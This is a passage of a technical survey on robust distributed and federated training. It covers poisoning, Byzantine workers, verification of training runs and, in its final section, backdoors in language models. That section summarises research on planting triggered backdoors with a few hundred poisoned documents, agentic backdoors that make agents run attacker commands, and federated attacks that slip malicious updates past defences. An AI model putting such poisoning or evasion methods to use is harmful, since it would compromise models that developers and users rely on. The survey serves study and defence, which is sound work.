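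They therefore assume a constant A such that, at every θ, each poisoned worker's average gradient lies within a distance A of the honest average. In softmax regression with inputs of length at most 1, A is at most 4, because neither average can be longer than 2. If the poisoner could enlarge the inputs, no such constant would exist. Squared-error regression has no such constant either if labels can be arbitrarily large. For neural networks, Peng and colleagues give no proof, but they measured the disturbance and found that it stayed bounded in the networks they trained.

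### What averaging and trimming guarantee

Let δ = f/n be the fraction of poisoned workers. Each of them pulls the average of all n messages away from the honest average by at most A/n, so together they move it by at most δA. The error of a robust rule depends instead on how far the honest workers disagree. Peng and colleagues measure this disagreement by ξ, the largest distance between any honest worker's average gradient and the honest average. (The ζ² of the earlier sections averages the squared distances.)

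The table gives the squared length of the honest gradient that can remain after long training, omitting constants. The numbers assume A = ξ = 1.

| | Order of the error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, at most | δ²A² | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean, at most | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 4 |
| Lower bound for any method that cannot identify the poisoned workers | δ² · min(A², ξ²) | 0.010 | 0.16 |

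Averaging matches the lower bound when A is at most of the same order as ξ. Peng and colleagues show that this happens in softmax regression when each honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker has. The gradient from a worker with only fives then differs from the others' gradients about as much as a mislabelled worker's does. When the workers hold similar data, ξ shrinks but A does not. With ξ = 0.1, A = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound for averaging is still 0.010, while the bound for the trimmed mean falls to 0.00016.

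Trimming does badly when workers hold very different data because it discards honest values that reflect data the other workers lack. Suppose that ten workers hold one digit each, one of them has false labels, and one pixel is lit only in images of fives. At the start of training, the model gives every class a probability of 0.1. For the weight that connects this pixel to the class "five", the honest worker with the fives sends a gradient of −0.9 and every other worker sends 0. The honest average is −0.1 and the plain average is −0.09, but the trimmed mean drops the −0.9 and returns 0, so the model cannot learn from that pixel even though the poisoned worker's value for it was harmless.

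The constant 4 in the table is too pessimistic for a model with one parameter. There, the trimmed mean always stays within the range of the honest values, so its squared error can't exceed ξ². For larger models, the proven bound is weaker than the table suggests, because it includes an extra factor of nine times the number of honest workers or parameters, whichever is smaller.

The guarantee for averaging holds for any δ below 1, even when most workers are poisoned, but its error bound contains a factor of 15. In softmax regression, if A is as large as the proof of Peng and colleagues allows, the guarantee no longer limits the error once δ is above about 13%, because the bound then exceeds the largest possible squared gradient.

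### Experiments with one poisoned worker in ten

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a small neural network on the MNIST handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. One of ten workers had false labels. In one attack, this worker replaced each digit or class number b with 9 − b. In the other, it kept switching to the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. The bound A also covers this adaptive attack, because it holds for every choice of labels at every θ.

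When each worker held data from a single class, every rule lost accuracy, but averaging lost the least. The trimmed mean failed on both neural networks. Averaging was still generally the best rule in this setting when two or three of the ten workers were poisoned. When the researchers divided the data evenly at random, most rules nearly matched the accuracy reached without an attack, and averaging was clearly worse than the others in softmax regression. This agrees with the label-flipping experiment of Yin and colleagues.

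The results between these extremes are less clear-cut. The table shows accuracy for the small network on MNIST when the poisoned worker flipped all its labels. A smaller β means a more uneven division of the classes. FABA repeatedly drops the gradient furthest from the average. LFighter groups similar gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

| β | Averaging | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
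|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.03 | 83.1% | 75.1% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

Averaging beat the trimmed mean in every row, but LFighter, which was designed for flipped labels, was about 11 percentage points better than averaging in the two middle rows. Under milder attacks, where the poisoned worker flipped at most 60% of its labels, averaging was the best rule or within 0.1 points of the best at every β of 0.1 or below.

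The advantage of averaging can be larger without a central server. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied workers that exchange models only with their neighbours. In this setting, a robust rule must handle the share of poisoned workers in each neighbourhood. If one worker in ten is poisoned, an honest worker with two neighbours may combine three models, one of which is poisoned. The error bound for a suitably weighted average depends only on the share in the whole network, which is 10% in this example.

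### Why the optimality proofs still hold

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that a Byzantine-robust method is optimal against poisoned data, up to constant factors and the condition number. In their setting, a poisoner may use any data, so no constant A limits the disturbance.

In the earlier example, where eight workers held 0 and two held 4, the error of the trimmed mean could reach 0.25. Averaging gives θ = 0.8, with an error of 0.16 if the fours are poisoned and 0.01 if two of the zeros are, so its worst-case error is smaller than the trimmed mean's. But if the poisoner replaces each 4 with 400, averaging gives θ = 80 and an error of 1,600, while the trimmed mean stays at 0 and has no error.

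An operator choosing between the two rules therefore has to compare A with ξ. Ignoring constants, averaging has the smaller bound when A is below ξ/(1 − 2δ). This threshold is 1.25ξ when 10% of workers are poisoned and 5ξ when 40% are.

### How many workers could an attacker control?

Averaging also looks safer when the corrupted fraction of workers is tiny. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research on federated learning had assumed implausibly strong attackers. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, corrupting 25% of the workers would mean controlling 250 million phones. Drawing on surveys and discussions with experts rather than measured attack rates, they judged that cost would limit attackers in practice to about 0.1% of workers for poisoned data and 0.01% for hijacked devices, which are harder to obtain.

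In the paper's simulations, the server picked a small random group of workers in each round and averaged their updates. On CIFAR-10, poisoning the data on 0.1% of workers lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and hijacking 0.01% of them lowered it to 82.9%. The losses on handwritten characters are less certain, because the figures in the paper's introduction and results section differ. Limiting how much data each worker could use made the poisoning attacks much weaker.

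The result for hijacked workers is less reassuring than it looks, because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the best accuracy the model reached in any round. They also report that under plain averaging the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one hijacked worker. With 50 workers selected per round and 0.01% of all workers hijacked, this happens after about 200 rounds on average. The operator keeps the reported accuracy only by saving a copy of the model from before that point and recognising that it is better.

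Later work supports the finding that small amounts of poison do little harm. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reports that poisoning all the data of fewer than 5% of workers reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. Even with 40% of workers affected, the harm was minor if only a quarter of each one's samples were poisoned. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that idealised tests often overstate the danger. However, it treats 1% to 10% of workers being malicious as realistic, which is at least ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for poisoned data. Of the 14 federated learning platforms it lists, 11 offer no robust aggregation rule.

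### Limiting the size of messages at the server

A server can impose its own version of the constant A by clipping. It chooses a threshold τ, shortens every longer message to length τ without changing its direction, and averages the results. After clipping, no message can be further than 2τ from the average of the clipped honest messages, so even Byzantine workers can move the result by at most 2δτ. In the first example, with four honest workers and one Byzantine worker, clipping at 2 changes the false message from −100 to −2 and the mean from −19.2 to 0.4, so the Byzantine worker can do no more damage than the poisoned one could.

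If only the data is poisoned, the workers still run the prescribed program, so they can do the clipping themselves. They could also rescale every input to length 1. A hijacked machine can skip these steps, so the server has to clip its messages.

Clipping limits only the length of a message, so a Byzantine worker can still choose the most harmful direction, change it every round and send vectors that no data could produce. Near the end of training, honest gradients become short, but the attacker can still send messages of length τ. With 10% of workers Byzantine, training can stall where the average honest gradient has length 0.11τ. Clipping also fails to satisfy the robustness condition from the first section. If all four honest workers in the example send 1, their variance is zero and the condition requires an output of 1, but the clipped mean is still 0.4.

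In simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, clipping protected the model about as well as the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum when at most 1% of workers were corrupted, and it required almost no extra computation. At 10%, attacks did serious harm despite clipping. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices hijacked, the model lost up to 5 percentage points of accuracy with clipping and none with the other two rules.

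A low threshold can also distort honest messages. If four honest workers send −1, −1, −1 and 4, their mean is 0.25, but clipping at 1 changes the mean to −0.5 and reverses the step's direction. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) found that clipping at a fixed threshold before a robust rule helps against some attacks but does nothing or causes harm against others. The paper's alternative adapts the threshold during training. It preserves the robust rule's guarantee, and it improved results most when the workers' data differed strongly.

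Another version, centered clipping, limits each message's distance from a reference point instead of the message's length. This can keep the error proportional to the disagreement among honest workers, but the server needs a good reference point. The proof in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) starts from a point that does not depend on the current messages and is already about as close to the true average as a typical honest message is.

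### What it costs to assume the wrong adversary

An operator who defends against hijacked machines when only labels are at risk can lose accuracy even without an attack. Peng and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with every label correct. When the data was divided most unevenly among workers, the network reached 80.1% accuracy with the trimmed mean, which still discarded messages, and 94.6% with averaging. When the division was nearly even, the difference was only 0.1 points.

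The opposite mistake has no such limit. If the operator relies on averaging because it assumes workers can change only labels, one hijacked machine can set the model's update to any value. A less obvious version is to overlook that the poisoner can also change inputs, and so make A as large as the software allows. Limiting the inputs prevents this only on machines that run the software correctly, so the operator must either secure the computation or clip at the server.

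## Can the defender undo hardware corruption by repeating or checking the work?

A server that owns the training data can undo hardware corruption completely, because it can give the same example to several workers and compare their replies. Suppose three workers compute the gradient on one example, and the correct answer is 1. If one worker is Byzantine and sends −100, the server receives 1, 1 and −100, and a majority vote returns 1. If all three workers are honest but the example is poisoned so that its gradient is −2, they all send −2 and the vote returns −2.

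When several workers repeat the same computation and vote on the result, poisoned data becomes a stronger attack than a hijacked machine. A hijacked machine can no longer do everything that poisoned data can, because the server chooses the example and the other workers outvote any worker that substitutes a different one. The only poisoned examples that still affect training are those that were in the data set before the server handed it out.

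Exact gradients remove the error floor of order (f/n) · ζ²/μ that f corrupted workers can force. The floor from bad data points remains. It is of order (b/m) · σ²/μ, where b/m is now the bad share of the whole data set and σ² is the variation across that data set. The server still needs a defence against those points, such as trimming the gradients of single examples, but it can run it as if every machine were honest.

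### Voting on every gradient

Chen and colleagues built DRACO on this kind of repetition. To tolerate f Byzantine workers, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1. All workers in a group compute the summed gradient on the same examples, and the server keeps the majority result. Each group contains at most f Byzantine workers and at least f + 1 honest ones, so the majority is always right. The trained model is identical to the one that honest machines would have produced, regardless of the shape of the loss or how noisy the gradients are.

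Repeating the work takes more computing time. With 15 workers, two of them Byzantine, the server forms three groups of five, and each worker processes a third of the batch instead of a fifteenth. Chen and colleagues proved that if f workers are Byzantine, no method can recover the exact gradient from the workers' replies with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each computation. With only 2f copies, the f Byzantine workers could all return the same false value, and the server could not tell it from the true value returned by the other f.

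The number of copies of each gradient depends on the number of compromised workers, not their share. Ten compromised workers among 100 require 21 copies, and 100 among 1,000 require 201. DRACO is therefore practical mainly when few workers are compromised. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it was several times to orders of magnitude faster than training with the geometric median, which is slow to compute for many long vectors. DRACO also assumes that one worker can compute a whole gradient, so it can't train models that developers must split across machines.

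### Getting by with fewer copies

Detecting a false result takes fewer copies of the computation than correcting it. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya (2019) assign each example to f + 1 workers. At least one of them is honest, so any false result produces a mismatch. The server sends the example to f more workers only when there is a mismatch, then takes a majority vote and removes the workers that sent false results. Each dispute removes at least one such worker, so at most f rounds have disputes, and over a long run each example needs close to f + 1 copies or fewer.

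The server can also settle disputes by doing a little of the work itself. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny et al., 2024) describes a method in which f + 1 workers each send the sum of their gradients. If two sums differ, the server asks both workers for the sum over the first half of the examples. They must disagree about one of the halves, so the server splits that half again and continues until it reaches a single example. For 10,000 examples, this takes 14 rounds. The server then computes that example's gradient and expels any worker that got it wrong.

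Each such computation removes at least one liar, so the server needs at most f of them per training round. In the conference version, *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (2023), a setting with ten liars required 48% less communication than DRACO. The server computed at most ten gradients, compared with 10,000 for each worker. With a single group of f + 1 workers, the method works even if all but one are dishonest. The first section's limit of one half does not apply here, because it was for a server that could not check any message itself.

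Another way to save work is to accept an occasional wrong vote. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) assigns workers at random to small groups of r, takes a vote in each group and then applies a robust aggregation rule to the votes. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, and groups of five, a group votes wrongly only if at least three of its members are Byzantine. The expected number of such groups among the 20 is 0.13, and about 87% of random groupings have no wrong vote. The expected number of wrong votes falls exponentially as r grows, while the amount of computation grows only in proportion to r.

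The result is approximate even when every vote is right, because the robust rule does not simply average the votes. The guarantee also requires the adversary to choose its workers before seeing the groups. If it could choose them afterward, ten compromised workers out of 100 could form a majority in three groups of five and control 15% of the votes instead of 10%.

For linear and logistic regression, the server can distribute coded data instead of whole copies. Suppose a calculation has two halves with answers a = 3 and b = 5, and four workers return a, b, a + b and a + 2b. The honest replies are 3, 5, 8 and 13. If the third worker sends 10 instead of 8, a = 3 and b = 5 still fit three of the four replies, and no other pair fits more than two. The four workers together store twice the original data, whereas three-way voting would require storing three times the original data.

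*Data Encoding for Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Optimization* (Data, Song and Diggavi, 2019) constructs a code of this kind that recovers the exact gradient whenever fewer than half of the workers are corrupt. The code relies on the gradient in these models coming from two multiplications of a fixed data matrix by a vector, a structure that neural networks lack. The guarantee holds even if the adversary attacks different workers in each round, but not if it can alter the data they store, because it could then corrupt every worker's data over time.

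The table compares the methods for 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine.

| Method | Cost | Gradient recovered |
|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 21 copies of each gradient | Exact |
| Extra copies after a mismatch | 11 copies, and 21 for disputed examples | Exact |
| Server settles disputes | 11 copies, and at most ten gradients per round at the server | Exact |
| DETOX with groups of five | 5 copies | Approximate |
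| Data encoding | Storage of 2.5 times the original data | Exact, for linear and logistic regression and similar models |

### Checking only some of the rounds

Gupta and Vaidya reduce the cost further by checking at random. After the replies arrive, the server decides with probability q to check the round. A worker that cheats in k rounds escapes each check with probability 1 − q, so the chance of catching it is

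1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

| Rounds in which the worker cheats | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

At q = 5%, a worker that cheats in every round gets an average of 19 false messages past the server before a check exposes it. Gupta and Vaidya argue that these early messages do no lasting harm, because gradient descent recovers from any starting point once the worker is removed. That reasoning fails for a worker that behaves honestly until the final round and then cheats. It has a 95% chance of escaping detection, and under plain averaging one false message can move the finished model anywhere. The server could prevent this by always checking the last rounds.

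The method also saves less computing than the paper's measure suggests. Gupta and Vaidya calculate the share of computed gradients that the server uses in each round and average it over rounds. With up to ten machines that may send false gradients and q = 5%, the average is at least 95%. But a checked round takes 11 times as much work as an unchecked one, so checking raises total computing by 50% even if no machine sends a false gradient. This is still far less computing than making 11 copies in every round.

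Participants can run random checks without a central server. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), the participants jointly draw random numbers to pick validators, who recompute other participants' gradients on public data instead of computing their own.

### Settling a dispute about a whole training run

A client who rents computing power may want to check an entire training run rather than single gradients. The client could pay two companies to train the same model, but if the results differ, it cannot afford a third run to find out which is right. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows how a referee with little computing power can decide between them. The method relies on hashes, short fingerprints of a file that change if any part of the file changes.

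1. Both companies train the model, save copies of its state at agreed intervals and send the referee a hash of each copy.
2. If the final hashes match, the client accepts the model. Otherwise, the referee finds the first saved state on which the companies disagree.
3. Both companies repeat the training between that state and the one before it, saving more often. They continue in this way until the dispute concerns a single training step.
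4. For that step, each company sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operator, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operator on which they differ.
5. If the companies name different operators or inputs, the referee checks them against the agreed model and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that operator and rejects the company that got it wrong.

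With 20 saved states at each level, the search narrows from 160,000 steps to 8,000, then 400, then 20 and then one. The companies repeat less than 6% of the training, and the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one of the companies training the model is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the client may accept a wrong model. For example, two colluding companies that return the same false result never trigger a dispute. Two honest companies that train on the same poisoned data also return matching hashes, so they don't trigger a dispute either.

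### Why honest machines disagree

All these comparisons assume that honest machines produce identical numbers, and ordinary chips often do not. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, rounding removes each small number and the sum is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

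Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts that they add at the same time. Different models split the sums differently, so their rounded results can differ in the last digit. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that neither the order of addition nor the rounding method is fully documented for the matrix units of Nvidia GPUs. A difference in the last digit completely changes the hash of the result, so an honest company could appear to be lying.

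RepOps, the software library that Arun and colleagues wrote for Verde, fixes the order of the additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can still compute many entries at once if it adds the terms of each in the fixed order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from single GPUs to a cluster of 48, on which they trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. The table shows how many times longer training took than with ordinary software.

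| Model and hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Llama-1B, one A100 GPU | 1.7 times |
| Llama-1B, one smaller T4 GPU | 4.7 times |
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters), one A100 GPU | 4.1 times |
| OPEN-1B, 48 H100 GPUs | 5.2 times |

The last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because Donaghy and colleagues measured against software that uses faster 16-bit arithmetic. The figure also leaves out the time spent hashing the model after every step. With hashing included, their throughput measurements imply a slowdown of about 6.7 times.

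In return, anyone can replay a single step of the OPEN-1B run on a consumer GPU and compare the result bit for bit. Repeating the whole run would take one machine too long, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check some of the roughly 85,000 steps. By the same formula for random checks, if volunteers replay a random 5% of the steps, a single altered step has a 95% chance of going unnoticed.

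A faster alternative is to tolerate small differences between results. *TAO* (2025) accepts a result if it lies within an error range measured for each type of operator, which lets machines use their normal fast software. However, a majority vote with a tolerance would let a dishonest machine push every gradient slightly in the same direction, which exact comparison would prevent.

### Faulty chips in large clusters

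Repeating the work also helps when nobody is attacking. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as wrong results that faulty hardware produces without any sign of an error.

Operators of large clusters now see silent corruption regularly. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six were 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in that run. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a higher share for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, where 37 interruptions made up 5.5%. That count also includes other numerical errors, so the rates may not be comparable. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the failures that appeared when Meta began training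 on AMD's GPUs at scale.

These counts cover only corruption that somebody noticed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and found that wrong values were generally rare but could be off by large factors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites ByteDance's warning that a single corrupted gradient can contaminate every worker's update.

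Rare errors are hard to find by random checks. If a chip gives a wrong gradient in one round out of 1,000 and the server checks 5% of rounds, the server needs 20,000 rounds on average to catch it. In the 32,000-GPU job, engineers instead ran the same short training job on single machines with identical data. Any difference in the resulting models pointed to a faulty machine.

Voting, by contrast, needs fewer copies when the faults are accidental. Independent faults rarely produce the same wrong number, so any answer that two machines share is almost certainly right. The server then needs only f + 2 copies to correct f faults, or 12 copies for ten faults, compared with DRACO's 21. This advantage disappears if the machines share a design flaw that makes them fail in the same way.

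### The order of the data and the random numbers

Checking each gradient does not cover everything a dishonest machine can influence, such as the order of the data. Suppose a model with one parameter has the loss (θ − x)²/2, and the data are fifty examples with x = −1 and fifty with x = 1. The best parameter is 0. Training starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and uses one example per step. If the two values alternate, θ ends at about 0.05. If all the −1s come first and all the 1s last, θ ends at about 0.99. Both runs use the same genuine examples and compute every gradient correctly, so the order alone causes the difference. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) demonstrates attacks of this kind on neural networks.

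A worker that picks its own examples has a similar power. It can look at the current parameters in every round and send whichever of its m gradients does the most harm, which gives back some of the freedom to react that poisoned workers are supposed to lack. A complete check therefore has to fix three things in advance:

- The data: the worker commits to its data set by sending a hash before training starts, so it cannot change an example later without detection.
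- The order: a public rule determines which examples belong to each round.
- The random numbers: they come from a seed that the worker does not choose. The server should announce the seed only after the worker has committed to its data, because a worker that knew the schedule could place its false examples to suit it.

Different GPUs produce different random numbers from the same seed, which complicates the last point. In OPEN-1B, each random number depends only on the seed and a position in the sequence, and the order of the data stays the same however many machines take part. A replay then confirms which data went into the model but, as Donaghy and colleagues note, it does not remove the biases in those data.

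### When the workers own their data

In federated learning the server has no copies of a worker's computation to compare, so the limits on exact recovery from the first section apply again. Liu reports that, for convex losses with one parameter, the server can still minimize a weighted average of the honest workers' losses, but it can guarantee a substantial weight to only n − 2f of them. With ten workers (n = 10), two of them compromised (f = 2), two of the eight honest workers may get almost no weight.

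Checking can reduce a Byzantine worker to a poisoned one, which lowers the worst-case damage on unseen data in the settings where the two adversaries differ. Each worker must prove that it followed the program on its committed data, with the prescribed order and seed. If the workers send momentum, the proof must cover the running average too. A hijacked worker can still see the parameters and decide not to reply. The server could expel workers that go silent, but it would also lose honest phones with a poor connection.

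Such a proof must not reveal the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a computation is correct without seeing its private inputs. Checking one takes very little time, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself, according to Arun and colleagues.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects running times reported for earlier systems. Kaizen, which proves complete training steps, needs 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, while the verifier needs 0.13 seconds. At that proving speed, each worker would spend ten days on proofs for 1,000 rounds. ZKAudit takes 328 seconds per step for a network with 3.5 million parameters.

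Proofs take less computation when training changes only a small part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for fine-tuning a language model by training a small set of added parameters, so 10,000 steps would still take about two days or more. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that many proof systems use whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places instead of floating-point numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that standard training software performs.

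Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving only how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. They estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. This guards against false claims about a finished model, but it doesn't limit what a hijacked worker can send during training.

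Trusted hardware can substitute for a proof and requires less computation. A processor with a protected area runs the training program out of reach of the rest of the machine and signs a statement of which program it ran. The computation runs only once, and the server checks the signature. The guarantee depends on the manufacturer's keys staying secret and on the protection holding against someone with physical access to the chip, who in federated learning may be the adversary. A defective chip can also sign a wrong result, so trusted hardware does not replace repetition as a defence against silent corruption.

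The defender can use a proof or a signature to enforce rules about the form of the data, but not to establish that a label is true. In softmax regression, if the program rejects every input longer than 1 and every label outside the list of classes, the limit A from the previous section also holds for hijacked workers, and so does the guarantee for plain averaging.

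## Do the guarantees rule out hidden backdoors?

The guarantees so far do not rule out hidden backdoors, because they limit a model's average loss and a backdoor can leave that average almost unchanged. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If the trigger appears in one input in a million and raises the loss there by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00001. A guarantee excludes this backdoor only if its error limit is smaller than that increase. In the earlier comparison with 10% of the data corrupted, the best guaranteed error was at least 0.014, or at least 1,400 times that increase.

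An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in honest data. The backdoor then doesn't raise the average loss on honest data, so a training method could reach the lowest possible loss and still produce a backdoored model.

μ-strongly convex losses are a partial exception, because an optimization error of ρ means the trained parameters are within √(2ρ/μ) of the best ones. If the gradient of the loss on some input has norm at most C in that region, the loss on that input differs from its value at the best parameters by at most C√(2ρ/μ). With C = μ = 1 and ρ = 0.02, the difference is at most 0.2. Neural networks lack this protection, because very different parameters can give almost the same average loss.

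Uniform stability does not rule out backdoors either, even though it concerns the loss on every input. It compares two training runs, and the adversary is present in both, so a backdoor that appears in both models does not affect the comparison.

### How many poisoned documents a backdoor takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether backdooring a larger language model takes more poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter in the main runs. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

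The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the backdoor worked.

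A limit on the corrupted fraction is therefore a poor measure of safety from backdoors. In the bound for thinly spread poison, the error is proportional to b/m, so a fixed amount of poison does less harm as clean data grows. But the harm to average loss can shrink while the backdoor works as well as before. An operator who plans for 1% corruption in a corpus of 260 billion tokens allows for 2.6 billion bad tokens, about 6,000 times as many as this backdoor needed. The corrupted fraction is still a natural measure for average quality, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how that quality falls as the fraction rises.

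The result covers only simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, according to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data could weaken a backdoor, but they did not test whether one survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

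Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more harmful backdoor can survive such training. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus of 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. The poisoned models performed about as well on clean tasks as models trained without poison.

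However, 0.1% of that corpus is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The amount of poison needed evidently depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. The experiment also cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters across model sizes, because all the models trained on the same amount of data.

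*SilentCall* (2026) found a higher threshold when fine-tuning an agent with 4 billion parameters. Across 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and it became common from about 1,000. The paper concludes that more clean data does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples, although its clean data sets varied only fourfold in size.

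*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) partly explains why backdoors are easy to plant. It analyses a one-neuron model that sorts points into two classes, where the attacker adds a trigger to a share π of one class and changes the labels of those points. A small attack barely affects accuracy on clean inputs, which changes only by an amount of order π². As π shrinks, the trigger must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2) if the model cannot learn new features, but only in proportion to π^(−1/4) if it can.

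The poisoned share of the data fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With that drop, the formulas would require a trigger 4.7 times as strong without feature learning and 2.2 times as strong with it. But the same kind of trigger kept working, so the theory explains only part of the effect, to the extent that a trigger phrase can be compared with a shift in a one-neuron model.

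### What a worker gains by controlling its updates

In federated learning, a hijacked worker can do more than Souly's kind of attacker, who can only plant data. Each worker usually trains the model on its own data for several steps and sends the change in the parameters, called an update, to a server that averages the updates. Averaging dilutes a backdoor that comes from one worker's poisoned data, and honest training in later rounds tends to erase it. But a hijacked worker can enlarge its update so that the backdoor survives the averaging.

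*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) called this model replacement. It exploits the weakness that Blanchard and colleagues had proved for weighted sums, but the attacker installs a model that works normally apart from the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who controlled 1% of the workers did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. For a model that predicts the next word, the paper's introduction compares 8 hijacked workers with 400 poisoned ones out of 80,000, while its results section compares 0.01% with 2.5%. Hijacking therefore needed either 1/50 or 1/250 as many workers as poisoning, depending on which section is right.

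Clipping removed much of this advantage. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier with 30 workers per round, one of which was hijacked. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. When the server clipped any update longer than 3 down to that length, the attack largely failed and ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

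In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) aimed backdoors at rare inputs, such as pictures of one airline's planes, which the model learned to label as trucks. If no honest worker has such pictures, the honest workers' updates do not correct the error. In the image task, poisoned data alone defeated clipping and a version of the geometric median, but it failed against Multi-Krum and the related rule Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

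Hijacked workers that kept their updates small got past every defence in the test. Krum even helped them, because it could discard the honest updates and keep the backdoored one. It also never selected honest workers who had correctly labelled pictures of the same planes, so it excluded people with unusual data. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) later described experiments in which an attack got backdoors past several defences by making malicious updates resemble honest ones.

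Inspecting the finished model does not solve the problem in general. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network matches a correct reference function on every input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every network.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained a guarantee for individual inputs by training many models instead of one:

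1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, based only on the example itself.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each group. Training must be deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same model.
3. For each new input, the models vote on the label.

Adding or removing one training example changes one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. Each vote that switches sides reduces the lead of 40 by two, so 20 switches produce a tie. The winning label is safe against 20 added or removed examples if it wins ties, and against 19 otherwise. Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, because the altered version may belong to another group. The label is therefore safe against ten altered examples if it wins ties, and nine otherwise. If the 30 dissenting votes were split equally among three labels, the lead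 would be 60 and the label would be safe against 30 or 29 additions or removals.

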